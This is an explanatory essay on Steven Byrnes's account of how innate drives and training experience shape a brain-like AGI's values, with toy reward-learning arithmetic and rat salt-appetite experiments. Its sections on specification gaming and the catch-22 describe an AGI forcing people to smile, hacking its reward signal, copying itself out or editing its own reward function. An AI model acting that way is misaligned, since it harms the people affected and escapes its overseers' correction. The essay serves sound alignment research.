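# Innate Drives and Training Environments as Sources of Values in Brain-Like AGI

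## Where a designer can set the values of a brain-like AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical form of AI that could do the full range of thinking that people do, from founding a company to starting a new science. Brain-like AGI would be a version that learns and plans by methods similar to the brain's. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who moved into AI safety research, has worked for years on what such a machine would want, and much of the subject's vocabulary comes from him.

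The designers of a brain-like AGI would have two main ways to influence its values. They could write its innate drives, the fixed rules that make some situations rewarding and others unpleasant before the machine has learned anything about them. They could also choose its early experience, including whom it meets, what it watches and which problems it faces. People also get their values from some mixture of innate drives and experience, but nobody designs that mixture for them, as someone must for a machine.

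### Reward, value and world model

Byrnes thinks the brain runs a form of reinforcement learning, in which it learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Suppose a woman goes out hungry on her first morning in a new town. She picks a street at random, finds a bakery and eats a roll. The next day she is more likely to take that street, and within a week she goes there without much thought.

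A person's *reward function* is the innate rule that makes some experiences pleasant, such as eating while hungry. In a machine, the reward function is code that turns each situation into a number, high for good and low for bad.

The *value function* is her learned estimate of future reward. Arriving at the street brings no reward in itself, but after a week it has a high value because a roll regularly follows. Her *world model* is everything she has learned about how the town works, including that the bakery closes on Mondays, the rolls run out by nine, and the footbridge saves five minutes.

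An actor-critic agent learns both how to act and how to score its prospects. The actor proposes a plan, such as walking to the bakery. In versions that plan ahead, the world model predicts the plan's likely consequences, and the critic, which is the value function, scores them. If the world model predicts that the bakery will be closed, the score drops and the actor proposes another plan. When a plan scores well, the agent carries it out and uses the resulting reward to correct the critic's estimates.

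The agent chooses using its value function, whose estimates the reward function trained earlier. The woman grew fond of this bakery because of both the hunger she arrived with and the town she arrived in. If she had arrived just as hungry in a different town, she might have grown fond of a noodle stall instead.

Byrnes adds that reward in the brain can depend on what a person is thinking as well as on what is happening to her, which textbook versions often leave out. For example, someone sitting comfortably can wince at a memory.

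### Two subsystems in one brain

In *Two subsystems* (2026), part of an online series about brain-like AGI, Byrnes divides the brain according to whether a region has to learn before it is any use. His division looks like this:

| | Learning Subsystem | Steering Subsystem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main brain areas | Cortex, hippocampus, striatum, amygdala, cerebellum | Hypothalamus and brainstem |
| Share of brain volume | More than 90% | Less than 10% |
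| Condition at birth | Untrained | Already working |
| Part in reinforcement learning | Actor and world model (chiefly cortex), value function (chiefly striatum) | Reward function |

On this account, a squirrel and a person have roughly similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but they want different things largely because their brainstems reward different things. In Byrnes's deliberately crude example, the squirrel's brainstem rewards buried nuts and the person's rewards high social status. Similarly, the same learning algorithm can become good at chess or Go depending on the reward signal programmers give it.

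The Steering Subsystem also needs its own senses. A dark shape that expands overhead often means a diving bird, and mice have a brainstem circuit that detects such shapes and connects directly to an escape circuit. The visual cortex might eventually learn to recognise these shapes too, but which of its neurons come to represent them depends on the animal's experience, so evolution could not connect those neurons to the escape circuit in advance. This is why mammals process vision in both the cortex and the superior colliculus, a brainstem structure.

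A designer of AGI faces the same difficulty. Code that issues a reward when somebody presses a button is easy to write. Code that rewards honesty is much harder, because honesty is an abstract concept that, if the AGI learns it at all, will sit somewhere inside an enormous learned structure with no labels. A designer therefore cannot simply write the desired values into the code. For this reason, Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from explicit goals. The hypothalamus has no circuit for debt, for example, so a wish to get out of debt comes from innate drives plus a great deal of learning.

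Byrnes thinks that any general intelligence probably needs a few innate drives, such as curiosity, at least early in its training. Programmers can choose the rest. They might copy human drives, such as the ones behind compassion or the fear of spiders, or invent drives that no animal has, such as one to increase a company's bank balance. He expects them to invent drives by default, since nobody yet knows exactly how the human social drives work. He also thinks a machine could be intelligent without those social drives, because a couple of people he has known, whom he describes as high-functioning sociopaths, understood the world well enough.

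### Does the cortex learn from scratch?

All this depends on a claim about the brain that neuroscientists have not settled. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (2026), Byrnes proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum at first produce signals that help the animal no more often than chance, and become useful only through learning within its lifetime. An artificial neural network with random initial weights starts out the same way.

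This is a narrower idea than the mind as a blank slate, because genes still supply the learning rules, the large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns. Learning can also be guided by an inborn standard. Byrnes imagines a bird whose brainstem can tell good song from bad at birth but has no instructions for producing it. The bird learns to sing by trial and error, and most people would call the resulting song instinctive.

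Some of his evidence comes from newborns. He cites Mark Blumberg and Karen Adolph, who argued in 2023 that the cortex does not control a baby's eyes, face, head or limbs at birth and takes over gradually during the first year and beyond. But studies of newborns are hard to interpret. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether babies imitate adults who stick out their tongues or stick out their own at anything interesting, including flashing lights. Even a three-month-old has had about four million waking seconds to learn.

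Other evidence comes from the brain's wiring. The adult cerebellum holds about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals, and Byrnes finds it hard to believe that a genome of less than a gigabyte specifies every connection. If the mixing is random at the smallest scale, the cells downstream have to learn what to do with the mixtures. Genetically identical fruit flies differ in the wiring of the comparable part of their brains. Byrnes also thinks that the whole cortex runs roughly one algorithm. That would be hard to reconcile with the cortex's many jobs unless each region learned its own.

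However, he says most of his confidence comes from spending years assuming the hypothesis, trying to explain facts of psychology and neuroscience in ways consistent with it, and finding that the explanations keep working. This is a respectable reason for him to believe the hypothesis, but it should persuade other people rather less, since he is also the one who judges whether the explanations work.

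Byrnes has drawn up a rough list of who agrees and disagrees with him, though he admits that few neuroscientists have considered the question in his terms. The computational neuroscientist Randall O'Reilly has endorsed the idea of a learning-from-scratch cortex in an interview. George Ellis and Mark Solms come closest to Byrnes's full view in their 2017 book *Beyond Evolutionary Psychology*, which draws a similar line between "hard-wired" and "soft-wired" domains of the brain. Byrnes infers from their general commitments that Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Joshua Tenenbaum would "probably strongly disagree". The first three belong to a tradition in which evolution equips the mind with specialised modules, while Tenenbaum's school of cognitive science models thought as a kind of probabilistic program.

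In an essay in the magazine Asterisk, a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain says the theory is far from validated in its details but finds support for its outline. The evidence includes a 2023 *Nature* paper in which Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. That is roughly where the variety should be if evolution customized drives and reflexes and left the cortex a more generic learner. The finding is less direct evidence about whether the cortex starts out untrained.

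If Pinker and Tooby are right, part of what makes values human may be present in the cortex from the beginning, and a designer who copied only the drives of the hypothalamus and brainstem would miss it. Byrnes holds that the cortex contributes a way of learning but no ready-made values. In that case, a designer would have to influence the AGI's values mainly through its drives or its experience.

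### Byrnes's formula, and where he puts the weight

Byrnes summarizes his proposal in a formula he calls somewhat oversimplified: appropriate innate social instincts plus appropriate life experience yields an AGI with prosocial goals and values. He uses "social instincts" to mean the innate drives and reactions that give rise to compassion, the desire for approval, spite and similar motives. He would keep some of these instincts and leave out others. Much depends on which instincts and which experience count as appropriate.

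He gives the reward function more weight than the training environment. In July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he imagined that a team had already worked out how the cortex produces intelligence and asked him what code to write for the reward function, the training setup and the tests. He called the choice of reward function "by far our most important intervention point". Programmers can write any reward function they like, and its equivalent in people leads to compassion and respect for norms, among many other things.

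Part of the case for this ranking comes from existing software. MuZero, a game-playing program from Google DeepMind, learns a model of its game and plans with it. *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* points out that if someone set MuZero's reward function to always return zero, the program would produce random outputs forever and never start fighting for justice. In a biological parallel, researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that orchestrate aggression, and others that orchestrate parenting and sociability. Asterisk describes work from Catherine Dulac's laboratory at Harvard on a circuit in mice that makes isolation unpleasant and pushes the animals to seek company.

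These examples make it hard to believe that a learner could pick up values without any drives, but they don't establish whether drives or training environments matter more. Two machines with identical drives might diverge a long way after different upbringings, and neither MuZero nor the mouse hypothalamus shows how far. Byrnes himself warns against expecting human results from copied human instincts, because those instincts have always operated in a human body, in a human culture and at human speed.

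His formula belongs to one of two broad strategies. For a "controlled AGI", designers start with a specific idea of what the machine should be trying to do, such as inventing a better solar cell without causing a catastrophe, and choose its rewards and other features to bring that about. For a "social-instinct AGI", they install an edited set of human social drives and rely on the process by which those drives produce good motives. Byrnes is currently much more pessimistic about the controlled route, though he sees no reason one machine couldn't draw on both. Either kind needs a training environment, because a machine that learns from scratch must learn what a solar cell or a friend is before it can care about one.

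### Turing's child machine

A precursor to the division of labour between drives and upbringing predates the term "artificial intelligence". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing looked for a way to program a computer that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He estimated that about sixty people might write the program by hand in fifty years if none of their work was discarded, and he wanted a quicker method. He observed that an adult mind is the result of its initial state at birth, its education, and other experience that wouldn't be called education. So he suggested writing a program for a child's mind and then teaching it.

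Turing did not expect to find a good child machine on the first attempt. The experimenter would build one, see how well it learned, change it and try again. Turing compared this process to evolution, with the machine's structure corresponding to heredity and the experimenter's judgment to natural selection. He hoped it would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace a weakness to its cause can probably think of a way to fix it.

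He also hoped that the child program would be short. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he presumed that a child's brain is something like a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism, and lots of blank sheets". An earlier report, *Intelligent Machinery*, had already suggested that the infant cortex is an "unorganized machine" and discussed how to educate such machines with rewards and punishments. Byrnes's picture also has blank sheets, but it has a good deal more mechanism, most of it in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and he looks for the origin of human motives in that mechanism. Turing was interested in competence, and Turing's paper hardly discusses what his child machine might come to want.

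Turing thought the environment had to supply more than rewards and punishments. If a teacher can communicate only through these, the amount of information the pupil receives cannot exceed their number. In his example, a child who had to discover the words of the poem "Casabianca" by guessing, with a blow for each wrong guess, would be hit many times before learning it. Turing therefore wanted "unemotional" channels as well, such as a language for giving orders. A brain-like AGI would have a broader channel, because its world model would learn from everything it perceived, whether or not a reward followed. This experience would supply the concepts that any of its goals had to use.

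Turing's category of "other experience" matters more for a brain-like AGI than it did for his child machine. Byrnes expects such an AGI to keep learning for as long as it runs (continual learning). Its designers can choose its childhood environment, meaning its experience before it acts freely in the world, but not what it encounters afterwards, when its values may still be changing.

### Why language models are a different case

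Unlike a brain-like AGI, a large language model first learns by predicting human-written text, and developers apply rewards only later. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, Byrnes attributes the abilities of these models overwhelmingly to imitation, of a kind he considers profoundly different from the way people copy one another. A child who overhears a swearword repeats it if something makes repeating it attractive, whereas a network trained on swearwords becomes more likely to produce them without any such motive. Developers therefore influence a model's behaviour through their choice of training text, even before they use a reward function.

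Byrnes therefore refuses to extrapolate from language models to brain-like AGI, and evidence about training environments from one should be applied to the other only with care. According to the essay in Asterisk, many AI researchers believe that sufficiently large language models can do without continual learning or a purpose-built world model, and if they are right about the route to AGI, Byrnes's model of the brain has little to offer AI safety.

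If AGI turns out to be brain-like, its designers will be able to vary its drives and its upbringing independently, which no parent or biologist can do. They could give a hundred machines the same drives and raise each one differently, or give each machine different drives and raise them all the same way. Which would determine the machines' values, their drives or their upbringing?

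## How an innate drive becomes a learned value

The woman in the new town had no feelings about the bakery until she ate there. Her first roll changed her opinion of the street, and how much it changed depended on how much better the roll was than she expected. Reinforcement learning researchers call this difference, the reward received minus the reward predicted, the *prediction error*. On the first morning she expected very little and got a good breakfast, so the error was large. By the end of the week she predicted the breakfast correctly, and her opinion of the street stopped changing. If she then found the door locked one Monday, the error would be negative and she would like the street less.

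In an artificial agent, any error adjusts the value function's scores for the concepts that were active in the world model at the time. When the agent later imagines a plan, the plan's score comes from those same concepts. An earlier experience can therefore decide whether the agent adopts a plan, even if nothing rewarding happens while it is planning.

The simplest version of the adjustment is a single line:

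w ← w + α(r − w·x)x

- x describes the situation as a list of numbers, one for each feature. Here a feature is 1 if it is present and 0 if it is absent.
- w is a matching list of weights, which record how much reward the agent has come to expect from each feature.
- w·x is the predicted reward. To get it, multiply each weight by its feature and add up the results.
- r is the reward that arrives, so r − w·x is the prediction error.
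- α, the learning rate, sets how far one experience moves the weights.

The arrow means that the result on the right replaces the old weights. Multiplying by the x at the end means that only the weights of features present at the time change. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a closely related rule in 1972 to describe how animals learn what a light or a tone predicts.

### A childhood full of smiles

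Imagine an agent that notices only whether a person is doing well and whether the person is smiling. Its reward is 1 when the person is doing well and 0 otherwise. Nobody knows how to write that reward function, but assume it exists. The learning rate is 0.1, and the weights on both features start at zero.

Everyone the agent meets in childhood is both doing well and smiling. At the first meeting, the agent predicts a reward of 0 and receives 1. The error is 1, and a tenth of it is added to each feature's weight, so both weights become 0.1. At the second meeting, it predicts 0.2, the error is 0.8, and both weights rise to 0.18. After ten meetings the weights are about 0.45, and they eventually settle at 0.5. The agent then predicts its reward perfectly, so meeting more people like these no longer changes the weights.

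The reward never depended on the smile, but the agent could not have learned that from this childhood, because any two weights that add up to 1 predict the reward in these meetings equally well. The designers wanted 1 for welfare and 0 for smiles, but the same meetings also fit an agent that cares only about smiles, with 0 for welfare and 1 for smiles. The agent ended up with an even split because it started from zero and noticed both features equally. If it had started with 0.8 for welfare and 0 for smiles, it would have settled at 0.9 and 0.1.

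The assumption that the agent notices smiles and welfare equally is generous, because a smile is easy to see and welfare has to be worked out. If the young agent has no concept of welfare, the smile gets all the credit for the reward and its weight rises to 1. By the time the agent works out what welfare is, it already predicts its reward correctly, so the error is zero and the new concept gets no weight. The order in which an agent acquires its concepts can therefore affect its values even when its reward function is flawless.

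Suppose the agent with two weights of 0.5 now meets people who are being forced to smile. They aren't doing well, so the reward is 0. The first time, the agent predicts 0.5, receives 0, and lowers the smile weight to 0.45. Each later forced smile lowers that weight by a tenth of its current value, so after ten of these meetings it is 0.5 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.17. The welfare weight stays at 0.5, because welfare was absent every time. If the agent kept meeting people with genuine and forced smiles, its weights would approach 1 for welfare and 0 for smiles, the only pair that predicts the reward correctly in both cases.

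All this requires the agent to keep learning. If learning stops at the end of childhood, the smile weight stays at 0.5 however many forced smiles the agent sees. The agent would then give the same rating, 0.5, to a plan to help a person who will keep a straight face and a plan to threaten a person into smiling. An agent that kept learning through the ten forced smiles would rate the helping plan at 0.5 and the threatening plan at 0.17.

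### The same rule with a faulty reward

Now suppose the reward is 1 for any smile and 0 otherwise, since programmers could build a smile detector. This time the agent starts with the ideal weights, 1 for welfare and 0 for smiles. At the first forced smile, it predicts 0 and receives 1, so the smile weight rises to 0.1. After ten forced smiles, the weight is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65.

| What the reward detects | Experience | Welfare weight | Smile weight |
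| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Welfare | Childhood only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Welfare | Childhood, then ten forced smiles, still learning | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| Welfare | Childhood, then ten forced smiles, learning stopped | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Smiles | Ideal weights, then ten forced smiles, still learning | 1 | 0.65 |

The learning rule worked the same way with both rewards, moving the agent's predictions closer to the reward it received. This brought the agent closer to what its designers wanted when the reward tracked welfare, but took it further away when the reward tracked smiles. If the features can count people, a plan to force smiles out of two people now scores 1.3, while a plan to help one person who won't smile scores 1.

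Designers also could not tell the two reward functions apart by examining the agents' values at the end of the sheltered childhood. An agent with the smile detector, raised from zero among happy smiling people, would settle at 0.5 and 0.5, just like the agent whose reward tracks welfare. The difference in drives would matter only once somebody forced a smile, and by then the agents might already be deployed.

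### Goal misgeneralization and specification gaming

AI safety researchers have names for both failures. In *goal misgeneralization*, an agent learns a goal that matches the reward in training but departs from it in new situations. For example, the agent that stopped learning with a smile weight of 0.5 had the right reward function but learned to value something that merely accompanied the reward. In *specification gaming*, an agent earns reward in a way its designers did not intend, because the reward function is flawed. An agent with the smile detector does this when it starts forcing people to smile.

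In *Reward Function Design*, a collection of excerpts from his posts, Byrnes uses "inner misalignment" to mean goal misgeneralization and "outer misalignment" to mean specification gaming. Other researchers use some of these terms differently. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) calls specification gaming "reward hacking" and introduces it with the story of King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and lost his food, his water and his daughter. Byrnes mentions a software example, a program that learned to survive forever at Tetris by pausing the game.

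*The technical alignment problem* (2026) argues that ambiguous rewards are an especially severe problem for AGI. Many value functions fit the same history of rewards and differ only in situations that haven't come up yet. For example, punishing an AGI for lying can produce the same history as punishing it for getting caught lying. A desire for the reward signal itself fits every possible history. An AGI that is good at inventing things will also keep thinking of plans unlike anything in its past, and past rewards give its value function the least guidance on those plans.

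Continued learning would remove some of this ambiguity, as it did with the forced smiles, but it creates what Byrnes calls a catch-22. If the value function learns to predict reward perfectly, the agent will be strongly attracted to a plan to hack its reward system and set the reward as high as possible, because that plan would produce a lot of reward. If the value function doesn't become accurate, the agent has by definition failed at inner alignment. For example, the agent with ideal weights and a smile detector had good values because they predicted its reward badly, until learning made those predictions more accurate.

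Designers might therefore want to stop value learning at a well-chosen moment, though that would also preserve any mistakes the agent had made by then. They can't judge how much experience an agent should have without knowing how good its reward function is, because more varied experience helps if the reward is sound but gives the agent more chances to find the fault if it isn't.

### What two weights leave out

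The rule above predicts only immediate reward, but a real value function must also account for rewards several steps away. The usual solution is temporal-difference learning, which adds the estimated value of the agent's new situation to the reward it just received. Turning onto the right street then counts as a gain, because the street already has a high value. With enough repetition, value can spread from a consequence to the action before it. Byrnes imagines fetching candy from a shelf so often that he finds himself walking to the shelf without thinking of the candy.

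The toy agent was also given its two features. A brain-like AGI would have to learn its concepts, and it could assign credit to the wrong one. In Byrnes's example, Tessa punches a man in the stomach. If he mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, he will be nervous around Jessa afterwards. Concepts can also change after they have acquired value. An AGI that wants to do what its user wants might at first assume that the user has one consistent set of wishes, then learn more psychology and discover that people want contradictory things. Byrnes calls this an *ontological crisis*, and something the AGI reads could cause one even after seven years of faithful service. He doesn't think it's obvious what the AGI would want next.

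The toy agent did not choose when to encounter smiles, but a real agent chooses much of its own experience. Overestimates in its value function tend to be corrected when the agent tries something and the result is worse than expected. But if the agent wrongly expects something to be bad, it may avoid it and never find out.

In Byrnes's account, the brain's reward system responds to thoughts, which the toy reward never did. Suppose you see a big spider and then close your eyes. The genome can build a detector for a spider in view, but it has no direct way to detect that a spider is nearby and out of sight. If reward depended on the detector alone, closing your eyes would end the unpleasantness, and you would gradually learn that unseen spiders are fine. Byrnes proposes that the brain learns to predict the detector's output from related thoughts, and that these predictions can trigger the innate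 reaction. The thought of the spider would then stay unpleasant, so you would not learn that unseen spiders are fine.

A smile also gave the toy agent the same reward every day of its life, whereas the reward an animal gets from food depends on the state of its body. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* models this dependence by giving a standard reinforcement learning agent a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its proper balance. The same salty taste can then bring a different reward when the body is short of sodium. This raises the question of what happens to values the animal learned before its body changed.

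### The rats that changed their minds about salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational “Wanting”*, studied that question in twelve rats. From time to time a metal lever slid out of the cage wall with a distinctive sound, and a pump then sent water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth through an implanted tube. A lever on the opposite wall came with a different sound and predicted sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing.

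The rats quickly learned to approach and nibble the sugar lever and to turn away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the experimenters injected them with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of severe sodium shortage. As far as the experimenters knew, the rats had never been in this state before. The next day the experimenters presented the levers again, but without salt or sugar, so that the rats could not learn by tasting it that salt now tasted good.

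The first time the salt lever appeared, the rats went straight to it. They sniffed, grasped and gnawed it, and pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behaviour towards the sugar lever hardly changed, and they still ignored the lever that predicted nothing. Later that day the experimenters gave them the salty water again, and the rats showed signs of liking it, but this didn't make the lever more attractive. Once the rats had recovered their sodium balance, the lever lost much of its appeal, again before they had retasted the salty water.

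The update rule cannot produce this behavior. If the salt lever has a learned value of −1, the taste of salt is now worth +1, and the learning rate stays at 0.1, the lever's value would rise above zero only after the seventh pleasant taste, but the rats needed none. They must have remembered that the lever meant salt, and their brains must have recalculated what salt was worth, with very little influence from the old disgust.

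How the rats did it is less certain. Robinson and Berridge use a formula from *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* (Zhang, Berridge, Tindell and colleagues, 2009). It adds the logarithm of a number κ (kappa) to the learned value of a cue. In the body's usual state, κ is 1 and its logarithm is 0, so the learned value is unchanged. In the new state, κ is much larger, and the added amount can turn a negative value positive. The formula describes the reversal but doesn't explain why κ rose for the salt lever but not for the lever that predicted nothing.

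In another 21 rats, the experimenters looked for Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. Seeing the salt lever while short of sodium produced far more Fos in several reward-related regions than the shortage alone, with the largest rise in part of the nucleus accumbens. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that inactivating the nucleus accumbens weakened rats' motivation for salt, but blocking only its dopamine receptors did not reduce their appetite for it. This counts against any account in which dopamine alone explains the role of the nucleus accumbens.

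In *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* (2024), Byrnes explains the reversal with his two subsystems. He proposes that the Learning Subsystem makes many specific predictions alongside its general estimate of value, and that one of them amounts to "salt is coming". The lever triggered this prediction both before and after the injections, but the Steering Subsystem responded to it differently, because an innate circuit there treats salt as good whenever the body lacks it. A shortage of salt can kill an animal, so evolution would favor an innate response over one learned by trial and error.

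### How far a drive can reach

A drive does not always override learned value so easily. Anthony Dickinson and Bernard Balleine, whose work Byrnes discusses alongside the salt experiment, trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar water and pull a chain for food pellets. Then they made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and disconnected both devices. Only rats that had previously drunk sugar water while thirsty favoured the lever. The others pressed it no more than they pulled the chain, as if they did not know that sugar water would be especially good now that they were thirsty.

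Byrnes suspects that timing explains much of the contrast. In the salt experiment, the lever was out for eight seconds, and salty water arrived as soon as the lever withdrew. In the thirst experiment, a rat had to press the lever, walk to a dispenser and open a flap. He proposes that specific predictions such as "salt is coming" fade within seconds, while the general estimate of value extends much further into the future. If so, an innate drive can quickly revise an animal's reaction to something imminent, but the animal's longer-term plans depend on what it has learned.

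In 1992, Balleine found that rats that had learned to press a lever for food while hungry still pressed it often after eating their fill, but did not open the flap to collect the food. Dickinson had a similar experience in Sicily. He ate watermelon one afternoon, drank too much wine and was sick in the evening. The next morning he set off thirsty to find more watermelon, and felt queasy only when he got close to the stalls.

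Byrnes acknowledges other possible explanations for the salt experiment. The rats may have been slightly short of salt now and then while growing up, and their ordinary feed was probably a little salty. They could have learned from this that salt is good when the body lacks it, and the reversal would then have depended partly on experience. He considers this less likely but worth checking. In 2026 he added that some specific predictions seem to reach further ahead in people than the watermelon story suggests. In *Big picture of motivation*, he presents his model as his current beliefs and says that neuroscience never has a consensus anyway.

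Even with these doubts, the experiment should worry anyone who hopes to judge an AGI by its behavior at the end of its childhood. The rats had learned over fifty lessons to avoid the salt lever, and an observer would have called the aversion well established. Yet it disappeared the first time they encountered the lever in a bodily state they had never experienced. If an AGI's drives also depend on its internal state, its designers will need to either raise and test it in as many of those states as they can or leave such drives out.

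### An agent with no reward at all

The update rule also implies Byrnes's point that MuZero would produce random outputs forever if its reward were always zero. If the weights start at zero and r stays at zero, the prediction error is zero in every situation, so the weights never change. The agent would not come to care about the people it grew up around, whether they were honest or dishonest. It might still learn a great deal about them, since its world model doesn't need reward to learn.

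*New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* connects this to a principle usually credited to David Hume, that no set of statements about what is can establish what ought to be. Byrnes thinks a cortex without a Steering Subsystem could learn only what is. He accepts Hume's principle and acknowledges that not everybody does, but the argument from the update rule doesn't depend on it.

But each adjustment also multiplies the prediction error by x, the features of the situation. If an agent with an excellent reward function never met another person, its welfare feature would be zero at every step, and its welfare weight wouldn't move either. An agent therefore needs both reward and relevant experience to learn a value. Because the two are multiplied, it makes little sense to ask which contributes more. How far the values move when a designer changes only the reward or only the experience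 depends on the particular drives and experiences.

### Refusing a rewarding drug

Unlike the salt-starved rats, which acted on a drive against what they had learned, people can act on learned values against a drive. In Byrnes's favourite example of goal misgeneralization, many people refuse to try a highly addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts. They would find the drug rewarding if they took it, but they judge the plan by their learned values and decide it is bad. Some people who are already addicted change how rewarding the drug will be. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and a person addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks the effects of opioids.

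Avoiding addiction seems wise to the person who does it, but Byrnes asks readers to consider it from the perspective of the programmer who wrote the reward function. The programmer specified that the addictive experience was good, and the agent makes sure never to have it. Such an agent is hard to predict from its reward function alone.

The example is less clear-cut than he suggests. A person who turns down heroin may expect that taking it would make her lose her job, her friends and her health, which also bring reward. If she is right, her value function has predicted her long-run reward accurately, and her refusal isn't goal misgeneralization. It would be goal misgeneralization only if the drug would have brought her more reward overall and her learned values led her to refuse it anyway. Her dread of addiction presumably grew out of other innate drives, such as the wish for other people's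 good opinion, so she is acting on a value that many earlier rewards built up and turning down one large reward that she has never had.

The example does show how an agent's values can go uncorrected. A person who never takes the drug never gets the reward that would adjust her estimate of it. *Reward Function Design* names two kinds of plan for which the adjustment would come too late, those in which an AGI smuggles out a copy of itself and those in which it edits its own reward function. The AGI would choose such a plan using whatever values it had learned so far. If it edited its reward function to agree with those values, what it learned from its training environment would have changed its innate drives.

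## Byrnes's social drives: what is fixed and what experience fills in

The agent that learned to value welfare and smiles had a reward function that detected whether a person was doing well. Nobody knows how to write such a function. People seem to have something like it, since most find it unpleasant to watch a friend cry, and Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how a brain could implement it.

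### The grounding problem

Suppose Phoebe hears that her friend Zoe has failed a driving test. A pattern of active neurons in Phoebe's cortex now represents "Zoe is sad", and that pattern has to trigger an innate reaction in her hypothalamus or brainstem. If the cortex learns from scratch, her genes can't make that connection in advance, just as a mouse's genes couldn't connect its visual cortex to its escape circuit.

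Byrnes calls this the *symbol grounding problem*. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he published in 2024 and revised in May 2026, he compares the world model to a huge list of unlabelled entries such as "pattern 387294". Some regions of cortex mostly handle sound and others mostly handle sight, which helps a little, but not enough. For example, you might feel very differently about learning that Xiu finds you cute than about learning that Fang does, even though both would reach you as the same kind of data.

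A learning algorithm could find the right pattern if it had a signal that indicated, correctly at least some of the time, whether a friend was sad. Byrnes tries to explain where the brain could get that signal.

### From a face in the doorway to a feeling

According to Byrnes, the human brainstem has crude innate detectors for other people, which respond to things like faces, voices, touch and gait. They trigger the *social attention reflex*, a fast, involuntary shift of attention comparable to a startle. He is confident that such detectors exist because nearly all animals have innate behaviors towards their own kind, such as mating, fighting and huddling. He doubts that people have innate detectors for particular facial expressions, since blind people seem to have normal social intuitions.

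A *short-term predictor* extends the reach of these detectors. It takes in whatever concepts are active in the world model and learns to predict an innate reaction, using the reaction itself as the correct answer. This is why a spider stays frightening when it is out of sight. A reader asked Byrnes why people don't become afraid of everything near a spider. He replied that if a spider jumps off an exercise bike once, the predictor picks up some weak evidence against exercise bikes, along with that basement and that lighting. Spiders on five bikes in five places would make bikes noticeably unnerving, and a run of harmless bikes would undo that effect. In the same way, Phoebe's predictors learn what goes with Zoe, so the social attention reflex can go off when Phoebe merely thinks about her.

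At this point the Steering Subsystem has a signal that a person is nearby, but no information about how that person feels. To get that information, Byrnes proposes a predictor that takes Phoebe's concepts of her own feelings as input and learns only while she is attending to those feelings. At those times, her concept of pleasure is active when she really is feeling pleasure, so the predictor can learn which of her unlabelled concepts represents pleasure.

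The rest of the time, the predictor's learning rate (α in the update rule) is zero. When Phoebe reads about a character in a rage, her concept of anger is active, but her body may be only mildly angry or not angry at all. A predictor that learned from these mismatches would gradually unlearn which concept corresponds to anger.

When Zoe comes in, the social attention reflex briefly pulls Phoebe's attention away from her own feelings. Her concepts of feelings no longer have to match her own body, so the ones that activate are those that best fit the rest of her thoughts, which are about Zoe. Phoebe has learned over the years that slumped shoulders go with disappointment, so Zoe's slumped shoulders activate the concept of displeasure, and the predictor responds to it. A gate that opens only during the reflex lets the predictor's output through, and the Steering Subsystem treats it as information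 about somebody else.

All this takes a fraction of a second. Byrnes calls it a "transient empathetic simulation" but thinks even that term may overstate what happens, because Phoebe needs only a learned association between how Zoe looks and some feeling, and doesn't have to imagine being Zoe. The output also has to be a feeling. If Phoebe imagines Zoe looking at a saxophone, the Steering Subsystem can't use the result, because no innate circuit responds to the idea of a saxophone.

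Beren Millidge offered a simpler explanation of empathy in 2023, which Byrnes disputes in *Against empathy-by-default*. Millidge argued that evolution didn't need to create empathy specially, because it arises in any brain that has learned to predict its own rewards. Such a brain would apply the same predictions to other people in similar situations. Byrnes replies that brains can feel differently about similar things, such as tofu and feta. The update rule supports his position. If Phoebe expects pain whenever Zoe burns a hand, and no pain arrives, each error shrinks the expectation until Phoebe stops reacting to Zoe's burns. This doesn't happen in Byrnes's circuit, because the predictor isn't learning when it responds to Zoe.

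### Friend, enemy and who is watching

A reading of Zoe's feelings gives Phoebe no reason to care about them. Byrnes adds two more innate quantities. One is a setting that runs from friend (positive) to enemy (negative). The other is arousal, a brief jump in alertness that is larger when more seems to be at stake. His description amounts to a multiplication:

reward = friend setting × arousal × the other person's apparent pleasure

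If Zoe is a friend and seems unhappy, the last number, which stands for her mood, is negative, and so is the reward. If she is an enemy, the first number, which stands for how one feels about her, is negative too, so the reward is positive and her unhappiness is enjoyable. Arousal is included because people react more strongly to a boss's mood than to a neighbour's, even when they feel equally warm towards both.

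The multiplication is innate, but most of the numbers being multiplied come from experience. Phoebe may react innately to height or eye contact, but she has to learn who her boss is. Byrnes leaves the friend setting mostly unexplained. He suggests that Phoebe's setting for a person drifts towards "friend" if thinking about that person tends to coincide with something good, such as food when she is hungry.

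An experiment with people fits this suggestion. According to the University of Southern California's Dornsife college, psychologists there found that people came to care more about someone after learning to associate that person's joy with a reward of their own. The effect lasted after the rewards stopped. One of the psychologists compared it to Pavlov's work on conditioning, and conditioning might explain the effect without any friend setting.

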